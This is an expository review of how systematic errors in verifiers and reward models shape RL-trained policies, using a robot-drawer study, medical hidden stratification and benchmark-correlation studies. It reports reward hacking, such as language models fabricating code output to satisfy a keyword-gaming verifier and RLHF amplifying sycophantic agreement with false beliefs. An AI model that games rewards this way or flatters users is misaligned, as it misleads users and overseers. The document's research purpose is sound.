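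### Random and systematic errors in training

*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) compares random and systematic errors by training language models on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. The scoring function was a *verifier*, which outputs 1 for an answer it accepts and 0 for one it rejects. The researchers started with a correct verifier and added errors they chose. They call an error random if its probability depends only on whether the answer is right, and systematic if it depends on something else in the question or answer.

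Random errors slowed learning but mostly left the final accuracy about the same. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a review of 58 studies, give the reason. If a verifier accepts a share $\rho^+$ of wrong answers and rejects a share $\rho^-$ of right ones, a right answer earns $1-\rho^-$ on average and a wrong one earns $\rho^+$. The gap between them is

$$J = 1-\rho^+-\rho^-.$$

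With 20% of each kind of error, right answers still earn more than wrong ones on average, though the gap shrinks from 1 to 0.6. In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi describe, a model trained with flipped rewards on 40% of the questions reached 72% accuracy, compared with 76% without flipped rewards. But a Llama model in the same experiment collapsed with 30% flipped.

Systematic errors in favour of wrong answers lowered accuracy far more. With a correct verifier, final accuracy was about 86%. When the verifier also accepted any answer containing the word "Certainly", accuracy levelled off at 64%, and when the word was "python", it fell to 0.6%. A model can open with "Certainly" and still do the sum properly, but to get "python" into its answers, the model started writing code and making up the output.

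A verifier's error rate at the start of training did not predict how much it would harm the trained model. One of Egashira and colleagues' verifiers accepted wrong answers slightly above or below the correct one. Another accepted them on one side only, so it made fewer errors at first, but training on it gave a worse result. Another verifier rejected every correct answer written in English, but this only delayed learning, and one model switched to Chinese.

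Real verifiers have such faults too. An audit cited by Gupta and Joshi found a mathematics checker that accepts answers off by one whenever the correct answer is 10,000 or more. Someone who tested it mostly on problems with small answers would hardly notice the fault.

### Hidden stratification

*Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) describes the same problem in medicine. *Hidden stratification* means that the data contain unrecognised subsets, and a model may do much worse on one of them than it does on average.

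One worrying example is a model that looks for collapsed lungs on chest X-rays. Its AUROC was 0.87 overall, 0.94 for collapsed lungs with a chest drain and 0.77 for those without. Doctors insert the drain to treat the collapse, so the model did worse on untreated patients, who are in more danger. About 80% of the collapsed lungs in the test set had a drain, and the overall AUROC gave little hint of the problem.

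### The mixture formula

Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) show in *CRITICHACK* how a high AUROC can hide systematic misordering. In their main task, a simulated robot arm must open the middle drawer of a cabinet whose upper drawer is already partly open. They sort the attempts into successes ($S$), *wrong-object failures* ($W$), in which the robot pulls the upper drawer further out instead, and other failures ($N$), most of which achieve little. Robometer, the reward model from Liang and colleagues, takes eight frames of each attempt as input and outputs a probability of success.

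Of the success–failure pairs that AUROC counts, $|S||W|$ contain a wrong-object failure and $|S||N|$ contain another failure. Adding up the correctly ranked pairs and dividing by the total gives

$$A_{\text{all}} = \frac{|S||W|\,A_{S,W} + |S||N|\,A_{S,N}}{|S|\,(|W|+|N|)} = w\,A_{S,W} + (1-w)\,A_{S,N}.$$

The number of successes cancels, so the weight $w$ is the share of failures that are wrong-object failures. Luo and colleagues report the figures for two sets of attempts. One set comes from a policy trained only on demonstrations, and the other comes from a policy with some prior training on learned rewards (the "warm start") and from later versions of that policy.

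| | Demonstrations only | Warm start and later versions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wrong-object failures | 72 of 424 failures | 3,636 of 14,652 failures |
| Their weight, $w$ | 0.17 | 0.25 |
| AUROC, successes against wrong-object failures | 0.539 | 0.372 |
| AUROC, successes against other failures | 0.914 | 0.959 |
| AUROC, successes against all failures | 0.850 | 0.813 |

For the policy trained only on demonstrations, the overall AUROC is 0.17 × 0.539 + 0.83 × 0.914 = 0.850. Robometer is little better than chance at telling the right drawer from the wrong one, but an evaluator would probably be satisfied with that overall score. In the warm-start data it does worse than chance on this distinction, and its overall AUROC is still above 0.8. With a weight of 0.17, a function could rank every wrong-object failure above every success and still have an AUROC of 0.83 if it ranked all the other pairs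 correctly.

Average accuracy was high for the nut-throwing robot described earlier because its data contained so few throws. Here, by contrast, 14% of the attempts by the policy trained only on demonstrations were wrong-object failures.

The same formula applies when the successes, instead of the failures, fall into two kinds. For the chest X-rays, it gives 0.8 × 0.94 + 0.2 × 0.77 = 0.91 instead of 0.87, so the three published figures probably don't all come from the same set of images.

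Pooling several tasks can also inflate AUROC. Suppose a robot succeeds on 90 of 100 attempts at an easy task and 10 of 100 at a hard one. A function that scores every easy-task attempt 1 and every hard-task attempt 0 has an AUROC of 0.90 over all 200 attempts, although it can't tell success from failure on either task. *RH-Detect* (2026) warns of this effect in benchmarks that combine data from several sources. *Bipartite Ranking Fairness through a Model Agnostic Ordering Adjustment* (2023) gives a four-term version of the formula, which separates pairs within a group from pairs across groups.

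### Success and wrong-object failures rise together

Luo and colleagues then took the policy that had learned only from demonstrations and trained it further with several different rewards. As a control, they trained it with the simulator's measure of how far the middle drawer had opened. Each run used 5,040 attempts. Before this training, the policy succeeded 17.2% of the time and opened the wrong drawer 14.1% of the time. The table shows the changes in percentage points, with margins of error of about 3 to 5 points.

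| Reward used in training | Success | Wrong-object failures |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Simulator's measure | +13.9 | +1.6 |
| Robometer | +10.2 | +10.9 |
| RoboReward-8B | +5.9 | +11.6 |
| Robometer's published training recipe | +5.7 | +11.1 |

Over eight runs with each reward, Robometer produced 8.3 points more wrong-object failures than the simulator's measure, with a margin of 3.3. Only the reward differed, so it very likely caused the difference in failures.

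This fault is hard to notice because success on the drawer task rose from 17% to 27%. By contrast, *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026) describes a simulated assembly task in which the predicted reward rose during training but the robot never succeeded. Anyone tracking the success rate would have noticed that problem.

Most new wrong-object failures came from attempts that had previously failed in other ways. Luo and colleagues compared the same test situations before and after training from the warm start. Of the attempts that had first failed in other ways, 302 became successes and 189 became wrong-object failures. Only 45 successes became wrong-object failures, and 50 wrong-object failures became successes.

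The effect also appeared on a real robot arm, with 120 trials for each condition. Wrong-object failures rose from 8.3% to 24.2% after training on Robometer in simulation, but only to 10.0% after training on the simulator's measure. The 14.2-point difference between the two rewards has a wide 95% interval, from about 4 to 25 points. Success rose from 10.8% to 17.5% with Robometer and to 20.0% with the simulator's measure.

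Robometer's scores apparently depend on the type of task but not on which drawer the instruction names. When the researchers rescored the same videos with the instruction "pick up the cup", the successful attempts' average score fell from 0.68 to 0.01. But when they changed the instruction from the middle drawer to the upper one, Robometer still gave higher scores to attempts that had opened the middle drawer (0.75 against 0.60). This is consistent with its 97.6% accuracy on cross-task pairs, since those pairs test only whether it can distinguish one task from another.

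Liang and colleagues show examples in which Robometer's predicted progress stays low while a robot smoothly does the wrong thing. These examples don't measure how often this happens, and Robometer's training recipe, which uses predicted progress, increased wrong-object failures on the drawer task.

### Which outcomes grow

On the starting policy's attempts, Robometer gave wrong-object failures an average score of 0.61, slightly below the 0.64 for successes. These failures still became more common, because a failure only has to outscore the attempts it can replace, even if successes score higher.

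This follows from the KL-penalty formula given earlier, applied here to whole trajectories. Adding up all trajectories with outcome $c$ gives that outcome's new share:

$$p_\beta(c) = p_0(c)\,\frac{\mathbb{E}\big[e^{r/\beta}\mid c\big]}{\mathbb{E}\big[e^{r/\beta}\big]},$$

where both averages are over the starting policy's attempts. When the penalty $\beta$ is large, $e^{r/\beta}$ is roughly $1 + r/\beta$, so an outcome becomes more frequent if its average score is above the average of all attempts.

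The drawer figures show the effect. For simplicity, the table gives every attempt the average score for its outcome and sets $\beta$ to 0.5.

| Outcome | Average score | Share before | $e^{r/\beta}$ | Share after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Success | 0.64 | 17% | 3.6 | 30% |
| Wrong-object failure | 0.61 | 14% | 3.4 | 23% |
| Other failure | 0.18 | 69% | 1.4 | 47% |

The other failures score so low that success and wrong-object failures both become more common as the others decline. Luo and colleagues did the calculation with individual scores and chose $\beta$ to match the rise in reward over eight training runs. They calculated increases of 9.7 points for success and 7.2 for wrong-object failures, compared with measured increases of 10.0 and 10.2. The formula can only change how often existing behaviour occurs, whereas training also creates new behaviour, which may be why the formula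 underestimated the increase in wrong-object failures.

Under strong optimisation, the highest scores matter more than the averages. In the warm-start data, 13 of the 16 attempts that Robometer scored highest were wrong-object failures. In another experiment, training could only choose among 24 fixed noise inputs to a frozen policy, and in one run it settled on inputs that led to the wrong drawer. Wrong-object failures rose from 8 to 54 out of 64 and successes fell from 12 to 4, so by then the success rate did reveal the problem.

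*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) derives the same condition for language models that agree with a user's false belief. For each question, a model wrote 64 answers that agreed with the false belief and 64 that corrected it, and public reward models scored them all. On roughly 30–40% of the questions, the agreeing answers had the higher average score. Best-of-N selection then made agreement more common on those questions and less common on the rest, as the condition predicts.

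Shapira and colleagues also show that, for a given gap between the average values of $e^{r/\beta}$, the shift is proportional to $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is how often the starting policy shows the behaviour. An unwanted behaviour that the starting policy almost never shows will therefore become more common only slowly at first, unless its scores are extreme.

### A check before training

The condition for growth depends only on the starting policy's attempts, so a tester can check it in advance. Luo and colleagues propose four steps:

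1. Run the starting policy once on the test situations.
2. Label each attempt as a success, a wrong-object failure or another failure.
3. Score every attempt with the reward model.
4. Flag the reward model if wrong-object failures have a higher average score than the attempts they compete with.

On the drawer task, a wrong-object failure can replace any other attempt, so its score is compared with the average score of all attempts. In a second task, the robot has to stack a bright red cube on a wooden block, with a decoy cube nearby that is either blue or almost the same red. The starting policy picks a cube mostly by its position, so swapping the cubes largely swaps which one it stacks. A wrong stack takes the place of a right one, and its score is therefore compared with that of a right stack instead of the average.

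Robometer gives higher scores to stacks from one of the two positions, labelled "favoured" in the table. A near-red decoy should therefore cause misordering when it is in the favoured position, but not when it is in the other.

| Task | Reward | Average score of wrong-object failures | Average score of competing attempts | Predicted to grow? | Wrong-object rate before and after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
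| Drawer | Robometer | 0.61 | 0.32 | Yes | 14% → 25% |
| Drawer | RoboReward-8B | 0.95 | 0.79 | Yes | 14% → 26% |
| Drawer | Robometer's recipe | 0.70 | 0.63 | Yes | 14% → 25% |
| Drawer, warm start | Robometer | 0.70 | 0.34 | Yes | 17% → 20% |
| Drawer | Re-rendered Robometer | 0.19 | 0.27 | No | 14% → 16% |
| Stacking, near-red decoy in favoured position | Robometer | 0.67 | 0.55 | Yes | 20% → 69% |
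| Stacking, target in favoured position | Robometer | 0.52 | 0.73 | No | 18% → 0% |
| Stacking, decoys of both colours | Robometer | 0.45 | 0.67 | No | 18% → 0% |
| Stacking, near-red decoy in favoured position | Re-rendered Robometer | 0.01 | 0.55 | No | 20% → 0% |

All nine predictions held. The increase from 14% to 16% counts as no growth because training on the simulator's measure gave the same result. The researchers made seven of the predictions before training and the other two, for Robometer on the drawer task, afterwards.

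This is a strong result, but it depends on knowing which outcomes compete with each other. Comparing wrong-object failures with all attempts in every study would have raised two false alarms on the stacking task, and comparing them only with successes would have missed at least two real cases on the drawer task. The study with both decoy colours required even more insight, because the near-red decoy, considered separately, should have caused trouble there too. Luo and colleagues predicted otherwise because the policy makes the same choice of position for both colours, and Robometer favours the target's position over both colours together. A tester who doesn't know how the policy makes its choices could easily pick the wrong comparison.

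The check takes between 120 and 512 attempts, compared with 5,040 for one training run. It requires no training, but it does require running the starting policy and labeling the results. A simulator can label them automatically, and on a real robot a person can label them by watching the videos. In the 120 real trials of the starting policy, Robometer gave wrong-object failures an average of 0.59, compared with 0.10 for all trials, so the check would have flagged it there too.

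AUROC before training was a poor substitute for the check. In the experiment with 24 fixed inputs, the growth in wrong-object failures had a correlation of 0.80 with the gap between their average score and that of all attempts, but only 0.10 with the AUROC between successes and wrong-object failures. These correlations come from only five drawer runs.

### Removing the credit for the wrong object

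When the check flags a reward model, training more gently only slows the growth in wrong-object failures. Subtracting the score that an attempt gets under the instruction for the other drawer makes the ranking worse, because Robometer doesn't score attempts correctly under that instruction either. The resulting score ranked successes above wrong-object failures only 19% of the time.

Luo and colleagues instead changed the frames they gave to Robometer. After each simulated attempt, they returned every object the instruction doesn't name to its starting position and rendered the eight frames again. If the robot opened the upper drawer and the instruction doesn't name it, the new frames show that drawer as it was before the attempt, so the robot appears to have achieved nothing. This method needs no outcome labels, but it does require a simulator and a list of the objects the instruction names.

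The new reward raised success on the drawer task by 14.1 points and wrong-object failures by 1.9 points, almost the same changes as the simulator's measure produced. On the stacking task with the near-red decoy in the favoured position, success rose from 19% to 82% and wrong stacks fell to zero. On the real robot, policies trained in simulation with this reward opened the wrong drawer in 10.8% of trials, compared with 24.2% for policies trained on ordinary Robometer scores.

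Rendering the frames a second time without moving anything back did not help, so the improvement comes from resetting the objects. A simpler rule, which gives no reward if any unnamed object moves more than a millimetre, failed badly on the drawer task. Of the starting policy's 88 successes, 85 also nudged another drawer, and training on this rule cut successes to 25.

### Looking for systematic errors

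A tester can sort failures into kinds and report accuracy separately for each pair of kinds. *The Fairness of Risk Scores Beyond Classification* (2019) introduced a similar measure, xAUC, to check whether a risk score ranks one group of people unfairly against another. For robots, the comparison should include pairs of failures, which an AUROC of successes against failures leaves out. Wrong-object failures increased because Robometer scored them far above other failures. Testing how a model ranks such pairs requires first deciding, for example, whether opening the wrong drawer is better or worse than opening none.

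The lowest of these accuracies, the *worst-group accuracy*, is more informative than the average but also noisier. Suppose a function is right on 90% of pairs in each of ten groups, and the tester samples 20 pairs from each group. There is a 36% chance that at least one group will score 75% or lower by luck. So a low accuracy in a small group is a reason to collect more pairs of that kind.

Plain accuracy depends on the mix of successes and failures, as well as on the mix of rising and falling steps. *OSReward* (2026) tests models that judge whether an agent has completed a task on a computer. Their accuracy was about 90% overall, but it fell by 20 to 43 points on a deliberately hard set in which 70% of the attempts were failures. The best judge scored 69.7% on that set, about the same as labelling every attempt a failure. Averaging the accuracy on successes with the accuracy on failures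 avoids this problem, because a constant answer then scores 50% whatever the mix. Many of the failures that the judges missed were attempts in which the agent wrongly reported that it had finished.

A tester can check whether errors cluster by comparing the number in a group of pairs with the number expected by chance. Noisy and Plate-blind each make 50 errors on 1,000 pairs, and 50 of those pairs show the blue plate. All 50 of Plate-blind's errors involve the blue plate. If the errors fell at random, two or three would involve it, and the probability of ten or more would be below 1 in 5,000.

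Testing many groups raises the risk of false alarms. *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing* (2023) uses resampling to calculate error bounds that hold for all groups at once, though a simple version of the method gives bounds too loose to be useful for all but the largest groups. *Reward Auditor* (Zang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) applies hypothesis tests to language reward models. It measures how a realistic change to the inputs affects the model's confidence in the right answer, and reports both the size of the effect and whether it could be due to chance.

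The attempts should come from the policy that will be trained. Expert demonstrations may contain no wrong-object failures, and any kind of failure missing from the data has zero weight in the mixture formula. The policy's behaviour also changes during training, so the test needs repeating. Gupta and Joshi cite a verifier that rejected 68% of wrong answers from a weak model but only 17% of those from a stronger one.

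Calculating accuracy by group requires someone to name the groups. *Beyond Metadata* (2026) notes that in medical imaging, the failures that matter do not always match the categories in the available records. Robot data can have the same gap. The RoboMIND data set labels real failures by cause, according to *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era*. But a tester with only "success" and "failure" labels can't calculate a separate accuracy for wrong-drawer failures.

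Oakden-Rayner and colleagues compare three ways to find groups. Experts can list them in advance, but may leave out an important one. A person can look through the errors for patterns but may miss rare ones; a radiologist noticed the chest drains this way. Software can also group the images by the model's internal features and look for groups with many errors. On the chest X-rays, 17% of the collapsed lungs in the high-error group had a drain, compared with 84% in the low-error group. This difference would have been a useful clue. On a set of bone X-rays, the same method found almost nothing.

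Automatic grouping can fail when it relies on the features of the model under test. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) points out that training encourages networks to ignore variation that seems irrelevant to the task. If a reward model has learned to ignore which plate the nuts land on, its features may not separate the two plates, though features from a different model might.

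People can also misread the high-error groups that software finds. *Where Does My Model Underperform?* (2023) found that even when most images in such a group fit one description, the model does not necessarily do badly on all images that fit it. *What Is Wrong with My Model?* (2024) therefore treats these groups as a source of hypotheses to test on all the examples that fit the description.

For text, newer tools search for faults without a list of suspected ones. *RewardExplainer* (2026) generates open-ended explanations of a reward model's scores, then checks them by altering answers and observing how the scores change. *UNMASK* (2026) looks for surface features that predict which answer a data set prefers. On RewardBench 2, it rediscovered known biases involving length, formatting and apologetic refusals. On the part of the benchmark that tests precise instruction-following, none of its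 95 candidate features was significant. That part may be free of such biases, or it may contain some that the tool cannot describe.

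## Whether static tests predict the behaviour of a trained policy

All nine predictions from Luo and colleagues' check were correct, but the check tests for only one kind of failure in one policy's own attempts. Engineers usually expect more from a static test, because they train on the reward model with the highest benchmark score and assume that it will produce a better policy than the others would.

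Checking whether static tests predict a trained policy's behaviour takes many training runs. Most of the evidence comes from language models, for which dozens of public reward models exist. The evidence for robots and simulated agents is thinner and mixed. EPIC and DARD separated good rewards from bad ones in small simulations, but EPIC failed to rank rewards written by language models. For seven of eight tasks, the expert-percentile test correctly predicted whether planners would succeed.

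### How such a study works

Researchers start with a collection of scoring functions and compute a static measure, such as pairwise accuracy, for each one. They then train a policy on each function, always from the same starting policy and with the same settings, and measure how much true reward each policy gains. A rank correlation shows whether functions with better static results produced better policies. Someone who only wants to choose a reward model may care more about the loss from trusting the measure:

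$$\text{loss} = 100\times\frac{R_{\text{best}}-R_{\text{chosen}}}{R_{\text{best}}},$$

where $R_{\text{best}}$ is the largest gain that any function produced and $R_{\text{chosen}}$ is the gain from the function with the best static result.

Several things can distort the measured correlation between static test scores and the performance of trained policies. Including a few very bad functions raises the correlation, because almost any test can separate them from decent ones. The "true" reward used to score the policies is usually another reward model, with errors of its own. Training is also noisy, so a different random seed or stopping point can change the ranking of policies that perform similarly.

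### Best-of-N against reinforcement learning

*RewardBench 2* includes the largest of these studies. The language model Tulu 3 8B SFT generated 16 answers to each question from seven sets of tasks, including mathematics, coding and factual recall. For each question, each of 113 reward models then picked the answer it scored highest. The Pearson correlation between a reward model's benchmark score and the average task score of its picks was 0.87.

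The design makes a high figure more likely. Most of the benchmark involves picking the best of four answers, which is nearly the same task as picking the best of 16. The researchers also chose a fairly weak model to write the answers. Stronger models got so many of their 16 answers right that the reward model's choice mattered less.

The same team then trained the Tulu model on 17 reward models with PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. Before training, the model averaged 54.1 on nine sets of tasks. The best-of-16 and PPO columns below use different tasks, so figures are comparable only within a column.

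| Reward models | Number | Benchmark score | Best-of-16 | PPO |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Same lineage as the policy, similar prompts | 9 | 49.8–68.7 | 48.0–53.8 | 59.5–60.7 |
| The same, but trained on flipped preferences | 3 | 6.1–42.0 | 20.8–49.8 | 38.0–56.4 |
| Different lineage | 3 | 69.4–72.9 | 54.7–56.4 | 54.5–56.4 |
| Same lineage, different prompts | 2 | 65.6–66.7 | 49.2–50.0 | 57.0–58.5 |

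A reward model's *lineage* is the chain of models it descends from. The three reward models of a different lineage started from Llama 8B Instruct, while the others started from Tulu models. These three had the highest benchmark scores of the 17 and were the best at picking answers, but PPO with the top one left the policy's score at 54.5, barely above where it started. The best policy scored 60.7 and was trained with a reward model that scored only 55.6 on the benchmark.

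Over all 17 models, the rank correlation with the benchmark is 0.79 for best-of-16 and −0.04 for PPO. The Pearson correlation for PPO is 0.72, which looks respectable, but it falls to 0.21 without the single worst reward model. The benchmark identifies reward models that will ruin a policy. Among the nine well-matched ones, it gives almost no help, partly because their policies all ended within 1.2 points of each other. (The PPO figures come from the best checkpoint of each run, which would hide any decline later in training.)

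It is not clear why lineage matters. The Llama-based reward models were good at choosing among the Tulu model's answers, so they can evidently rank what the policy writes at the start of training. The researchers found that reward models rank text from their own base model slightly higher than other reward models do. This might pull a Tulu policy towards the style of a different base model, but they did not test this explanation. The gap remained when they reduced the KL penalty, and other benchmarks showed the same pattern. Still, the evidence for a lineage effect comes from only three reward models from one other lineage and a single starting policy.

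### Accuracy and overoptimisation

PPO can also fail by optimising the learned reward too far. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) describes the usual course of this *overoptimisation*, in which the learned reward keeps rising during training while the true reward rises for a while and then often starts to fall.

Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, studied whether accuracy predicts this. They trained ten reward models on the same data, with a different share of the labels flipped for each. Each model in turn played the true reward while the other nine served as imperfect substitutes, which gave 90 pairs. For each pair they measured

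$$\frac{J(\pi)-J(\pi_0)}{J(\pi^*)-J(\pi_0)},$$

where $J$ is the average true reward, $\pi_0$ the starting policy, $\pi$ the policy optimised for the substitute and $\pi^*$ the one optimised for the true reward with the same settings. A value of 1 means that using the substitute cost nothing.

The Spearman correlation between accuracy and this measure was 0.75 for best-of-N and 0.61 for PPO. Both are higher than the PPO figures from *RewardBench 2*, probably because the ten models differed only in how many labels the researchers had flipped. The 90 pairs also reuse the same ten reward models, so they contain less information than 90 independent pairs would. Even here, the most accurate substitute often did not produce the best policy. Its policy's mean reciprocal rank (the average of 1/rank) was 0.52 for PPO, compared with 0.31 for a random choice among the nine substitutes.

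Accuracy on mathematics prompts had a correlation of 0.61 with best-of-N results on mathematics, compared with 0.24 to 0.34 for accuracy on chat, coding or safety prompts. Under PPO, the correlation between mathematics accuracy and mathematics results was only 0.15, perhaps because training on one type of prompt affects results on the others. Rewriting more of the test prompts also steadily weakened the PPO correlation.

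Testing on the policy's own answers did not reliably improve prediction, but the quality of the answers mattered. The most predictive tests compared middling answers with poor ones for best-of-N, and good answers with middling ones for PPO. This makes sense if PPO moves the policy further from its starting point. Best-of-N has a KL divergence of $\log N-(N-1)/N$ from the starting policy, which is only 1.8 for 16 answers, while the PPO runs had no KL penalty to limit how far the policy moved. Scoring five answers per prompt instead of two raised the correlation only slightly, from 0.64 to 0.67 for PPO.

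Accuracy would predict overoptimisation well if all errors were random. Suppose the learned score is the true score plus independent noise, both normally distributed, with variances $\sigma_r^2$ and $\sigma^2$. An answer whose learned score is $x$ above average then has a true score that is on average $d\,x$ above average, with

$$d=\frac{\sigma_r^2}{\sigma_r^2+\sigma^2},\qquad \text{accuracy}=\frac12+\frac{\arcsin\sqrt d}{\pi}.$$

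Half of any gain in the learned score is real at 75% accuracy, and about nine tenths is real at 90%, so more optimisation always helps in these cases.

Wen and colleagues' best-of-N results did not always follow this pattern. With one model as the true reward, the true score hardly fell as optimisation continued. With another, the true score fell for nearly every substitute, including ones with similar accuracy. Normally distributed noise independent of the true score cannot cause this fall, so the substitutes' errors must have had some structure, as the wrong-drawer scores did in Luo and colleagues' experiments.

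### A small study with a large claim

Ma, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Personalized RewardBench*, ask whether a more specific benchmark predicts policy behaviour better. Each of their 2,830 pairs contains two good answers to a user's question, but only one meets a list of what that user wants. They optimised a small language model, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, with six reward models, and a larger model judged its answers against the same lists.

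| Benchmark | Spearman, best-of-16 | Spearman, PPO |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chatbot Arena-Personalized | 0.09 | 0.03 |
| PRISM-Personalized | 0.09 | 0.14 |
| Personalized RewardBench | 0.26 | 0.37 |

The paper describes accuracy on its benchmark as "a faithful predictor" of how a reward model will steer a policy, but six reward models are far too few to support this. A random ordering of six would reach a correlation of 0.37 or more about a quarter of the time, and swapping two neighbours in the ranking can change the correlation by up to 0.29. The paper gives narrow error margins for each model's accuracy, based on roughly 1,000 pairs per subject area, but more pairs don't reduce the uncertainty that comes from having only six models. The comparison also favours the new benchmark because the final judging used the benchmark's own questions and lists. That is a sensible way to build a test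 for a known use, but it doesn't show that the benchmark would predict results elsewhere.

### Why a correct ranking can teach slowly

PPO is a *policy gradient* method. These methods sample answers from the policy, then make answers that score above the policy's average more likely and the rest less likely. The size of each step depends on how much the scores vary. In a simple model where each answer has a list of numerical features, the gradient's length is at most that of the longest feature vector times the standard deviation of the scores.

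*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) showed that low variance in a reward model's scores for a policy's answers slows policy gradient training, however accurate the reward model is. For example, suppose a policy gives two answers equally often, and one reward model scores them 0 and 1 while another scores them 0.50 and 0.52. Both rank the answers correctly, but the bound on the gradient is 50 times smaller for the second. Many training programs rescale the scores in each batch, which removes an overall difference in scale. Rescaling doesn't help when answers to the same prompt get nearly equal scores and only the averages for different prompts are far apart.

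The variance also depends on the policy, because a reward model may give one policy's answers clearly different scores and another's nearly the same score. The paper therefore measures accuracy on the prompts used for training, and warns that benchmark accuracy may mislead when those prompts or the policy's answers differ from those in the benchmark.

### Errors that help

Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, go further and argue that some wrong scores improve training. A language model can represent each answer's probability by a number called a *logit*. Raising one answer's logit makes that answer more likely relative to the others. In the simplest case, where answers share no features, policy gradient training changes the logit of answer $y$ at the rate

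$$\pi(y)\,\big(r(y)-V\big),$$

where $\pi(y)$ is the answer's current probability, $r(y)$ its score and $V$ the policy's average score. An answer therefore gains quickly if it scores well and is already common. When answers do share features, each one also pulls similar answers along with it.

Shang and colleagues simulate a policy with one excellent answer, one mediocre answer and three bad ones. The table shows how fast each logit changes at the start, first with the true reward and then with a reward that wrongly gives the mediocre answer the lowest possible score, −1.

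| Answer | Probability | True reward | Change with true reward | Change with mediocre answer at −1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Excellent | 0.05 | 1 | +0.05 | +0.095 |
| Mediocre | 0.50 | 0.8 | +0.40 | −0.05 |
| Each bad answer | 0.15 | −1 | −0.15 | −0.015 |

With the true reward, the mediocre answer's logit grows eight times as fast as the excellent one's. The excellent answer becomes less likely at first, because the mediocre one takes up so much of the probability. Once the policy gives the mediocre answer almost every time, the average score is close to 0.8. The mediocre answer then has almost no advantage left, and the excellent one is too rare to have much effect, so learning stalls. With the wrong reward, only the excellent answer's logit rises.

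The paper proves that the delay can be arbitrarily long if the excellent answer is rare enough at the start. This result depends on the two answers sharing few features. If they share many, rewarding the mediocre answer can also help the policy learn the excellent one. Lowering the mediocre answer's reward can then make the excellent answer harder to learn and, in some cases, keep the policy from ever converging on it.

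This analysis leads to five types of error:

- *Benign, low score.* A wrong score below the policy's initial average usually does no harm, because the answer loses probability anyway. The exception is the best answer, which must not score low.
- *Benign, rare answer.* A wrong score for an answer the policy almost never gives has little effect.
- *Beneficial.* A low score for a mediocre answer that is more common than the best one can speed up learning.
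- *Harmful, reward hacking.* A bad answer that scores above the best one can take over the policy.
- *Harmful, stalling.* A bad answer with a middling score can hold up learning if it is more common than the best answer, even though it would lose in the end.

The claim about rare answers covers short training runs from a fixed start, not policies that fully maximise the learned reward. It is therefore consistent with the nut-throwing robot, whose rare throws became dominant once a policy maximised that reward. The proof requires the answer's starting probability to be at most $2\epsilon/(\Delta e^{10B^2T})$, where $T$ is the training time, $\Delta$ the largest error, $B$ the length of the longest feature vector and $\epsilon$ the largest acceptable change in the policy. With $B=1$, each extra unit of training time divides this limit by about 22,000.

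The theory assumes a single prompt, exact gradients and a much simpler policy than a real language model. Shang and colleagues tested part of it by training Qwen3-1.7B to follow two writing rules at once. One reward gave half credit for each rule, and the other gave credit only when the answer followed both. When one rule was much easier at the start, the model trained with half credit learned only that one. With credit only for full success, the model learned both rules in half of the runs and neither in the other half. When the model began equally good at both rules, both rewards tended to work well. Partial credit can therefore stall a policy, but without it the policy may learn nothing when full success is rare.

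### Counting only the errors that may do harm

Ordinary accuracy treats all ranking errors alike. Shang and colleagues' *harm-aware accuracy* forgives errors where the rejected answers all score below the policy's average. For a prompt with a preferred answer $y^+$ and rejected answers $y_k^-$, the reward model passes if

$$\max_k r(y_k^-) < \max\{\,r(y^+),\ \bar V\,\},$$

where $\bar V$ is its average score for ten answers drawn from the policy. The measure trains nothing, but it does require the starting policy, so the same reward model gets a different result for each policy. Weighting the pairs by how likely the policy is to write the answers did not consistently help.

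To compare the measures, the researchers trained four language models on 13 public reward models, three times each, and used another reward model, ArmoRM, as the true reward. Their published results give the following rank correlations between each measure and the gain in true reward, and the percentage of the best possible gain that an engineer would lose by relying on that measure. The first two measures use prompts from the training set, and the third is ordinary accuracy on RewardBench 2.

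| Language model | Correlation: accuracy | Correlation: harm-aware | Correlation: RewardBench 2 | Loss: accuracy | Loss: harm-aware | Loss: RewardBench 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.14 | 0.29 | −0.24 | 26% | 0% | 28% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | −0.11 | 0.4 | −0.40 | 18% | 0% | 24% |
| OLMo 2 1B | −0.21 | −0.18 | −0.89 | 16% | 22% | 25% |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 0.34 | 0.34 | 0.18 | 3% | 3% | 6% |

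Harm-aware accuracy strengthens the correlation for the two Llama models and barely changes it for the others. With 13 reward models, a correlation weaker than about ±0.55 could plausibly be due to chance, and only the −0.89 is stronger than that. The improvement is therefore suggestive at best, although the researchers saw similar trends for the smaller Llama model with another set of prompts and with another model as the true reward. They say that robust evaluation of reward models remains an open problem.

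The same reward model can improve one policy and harm another, so no single accuracy figure can predict its effect on every policy. InternLM2-1.8B-reward had the sixth-highest accuracy of the 13 reward models on the training prompts. It produced the largest gain for OLMo and the smallest for the larger Llama model, while the smaller Llama model and Qwen ended far below where they had started. RM-Gemma-2B had the lowest accuracy on both the training prompts and RewardBench 2, but it produced the second-largest gain for both OLMo and the larger Llama model.

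### The same benchmark with opposite results

*RewardBench 2* describes its scores as highly correlated with downstream performance, but in Shang and colleagues' runs a higher score on it mostly went with a worse policy. The two findings conflict less than they seem to, because the strong result in *RewardBench 2* is for best-of-N, and Shang and colleagues used only reinforcement learning. For PPO, *RewardBench 2* also reports that good and mediocre reward models produced similar policies and that the top-scoring ones did badly. It calls a good benchmark score necessary but not sufficient for training, and advises engineers to apply a top reward model's recipe to their own base model.

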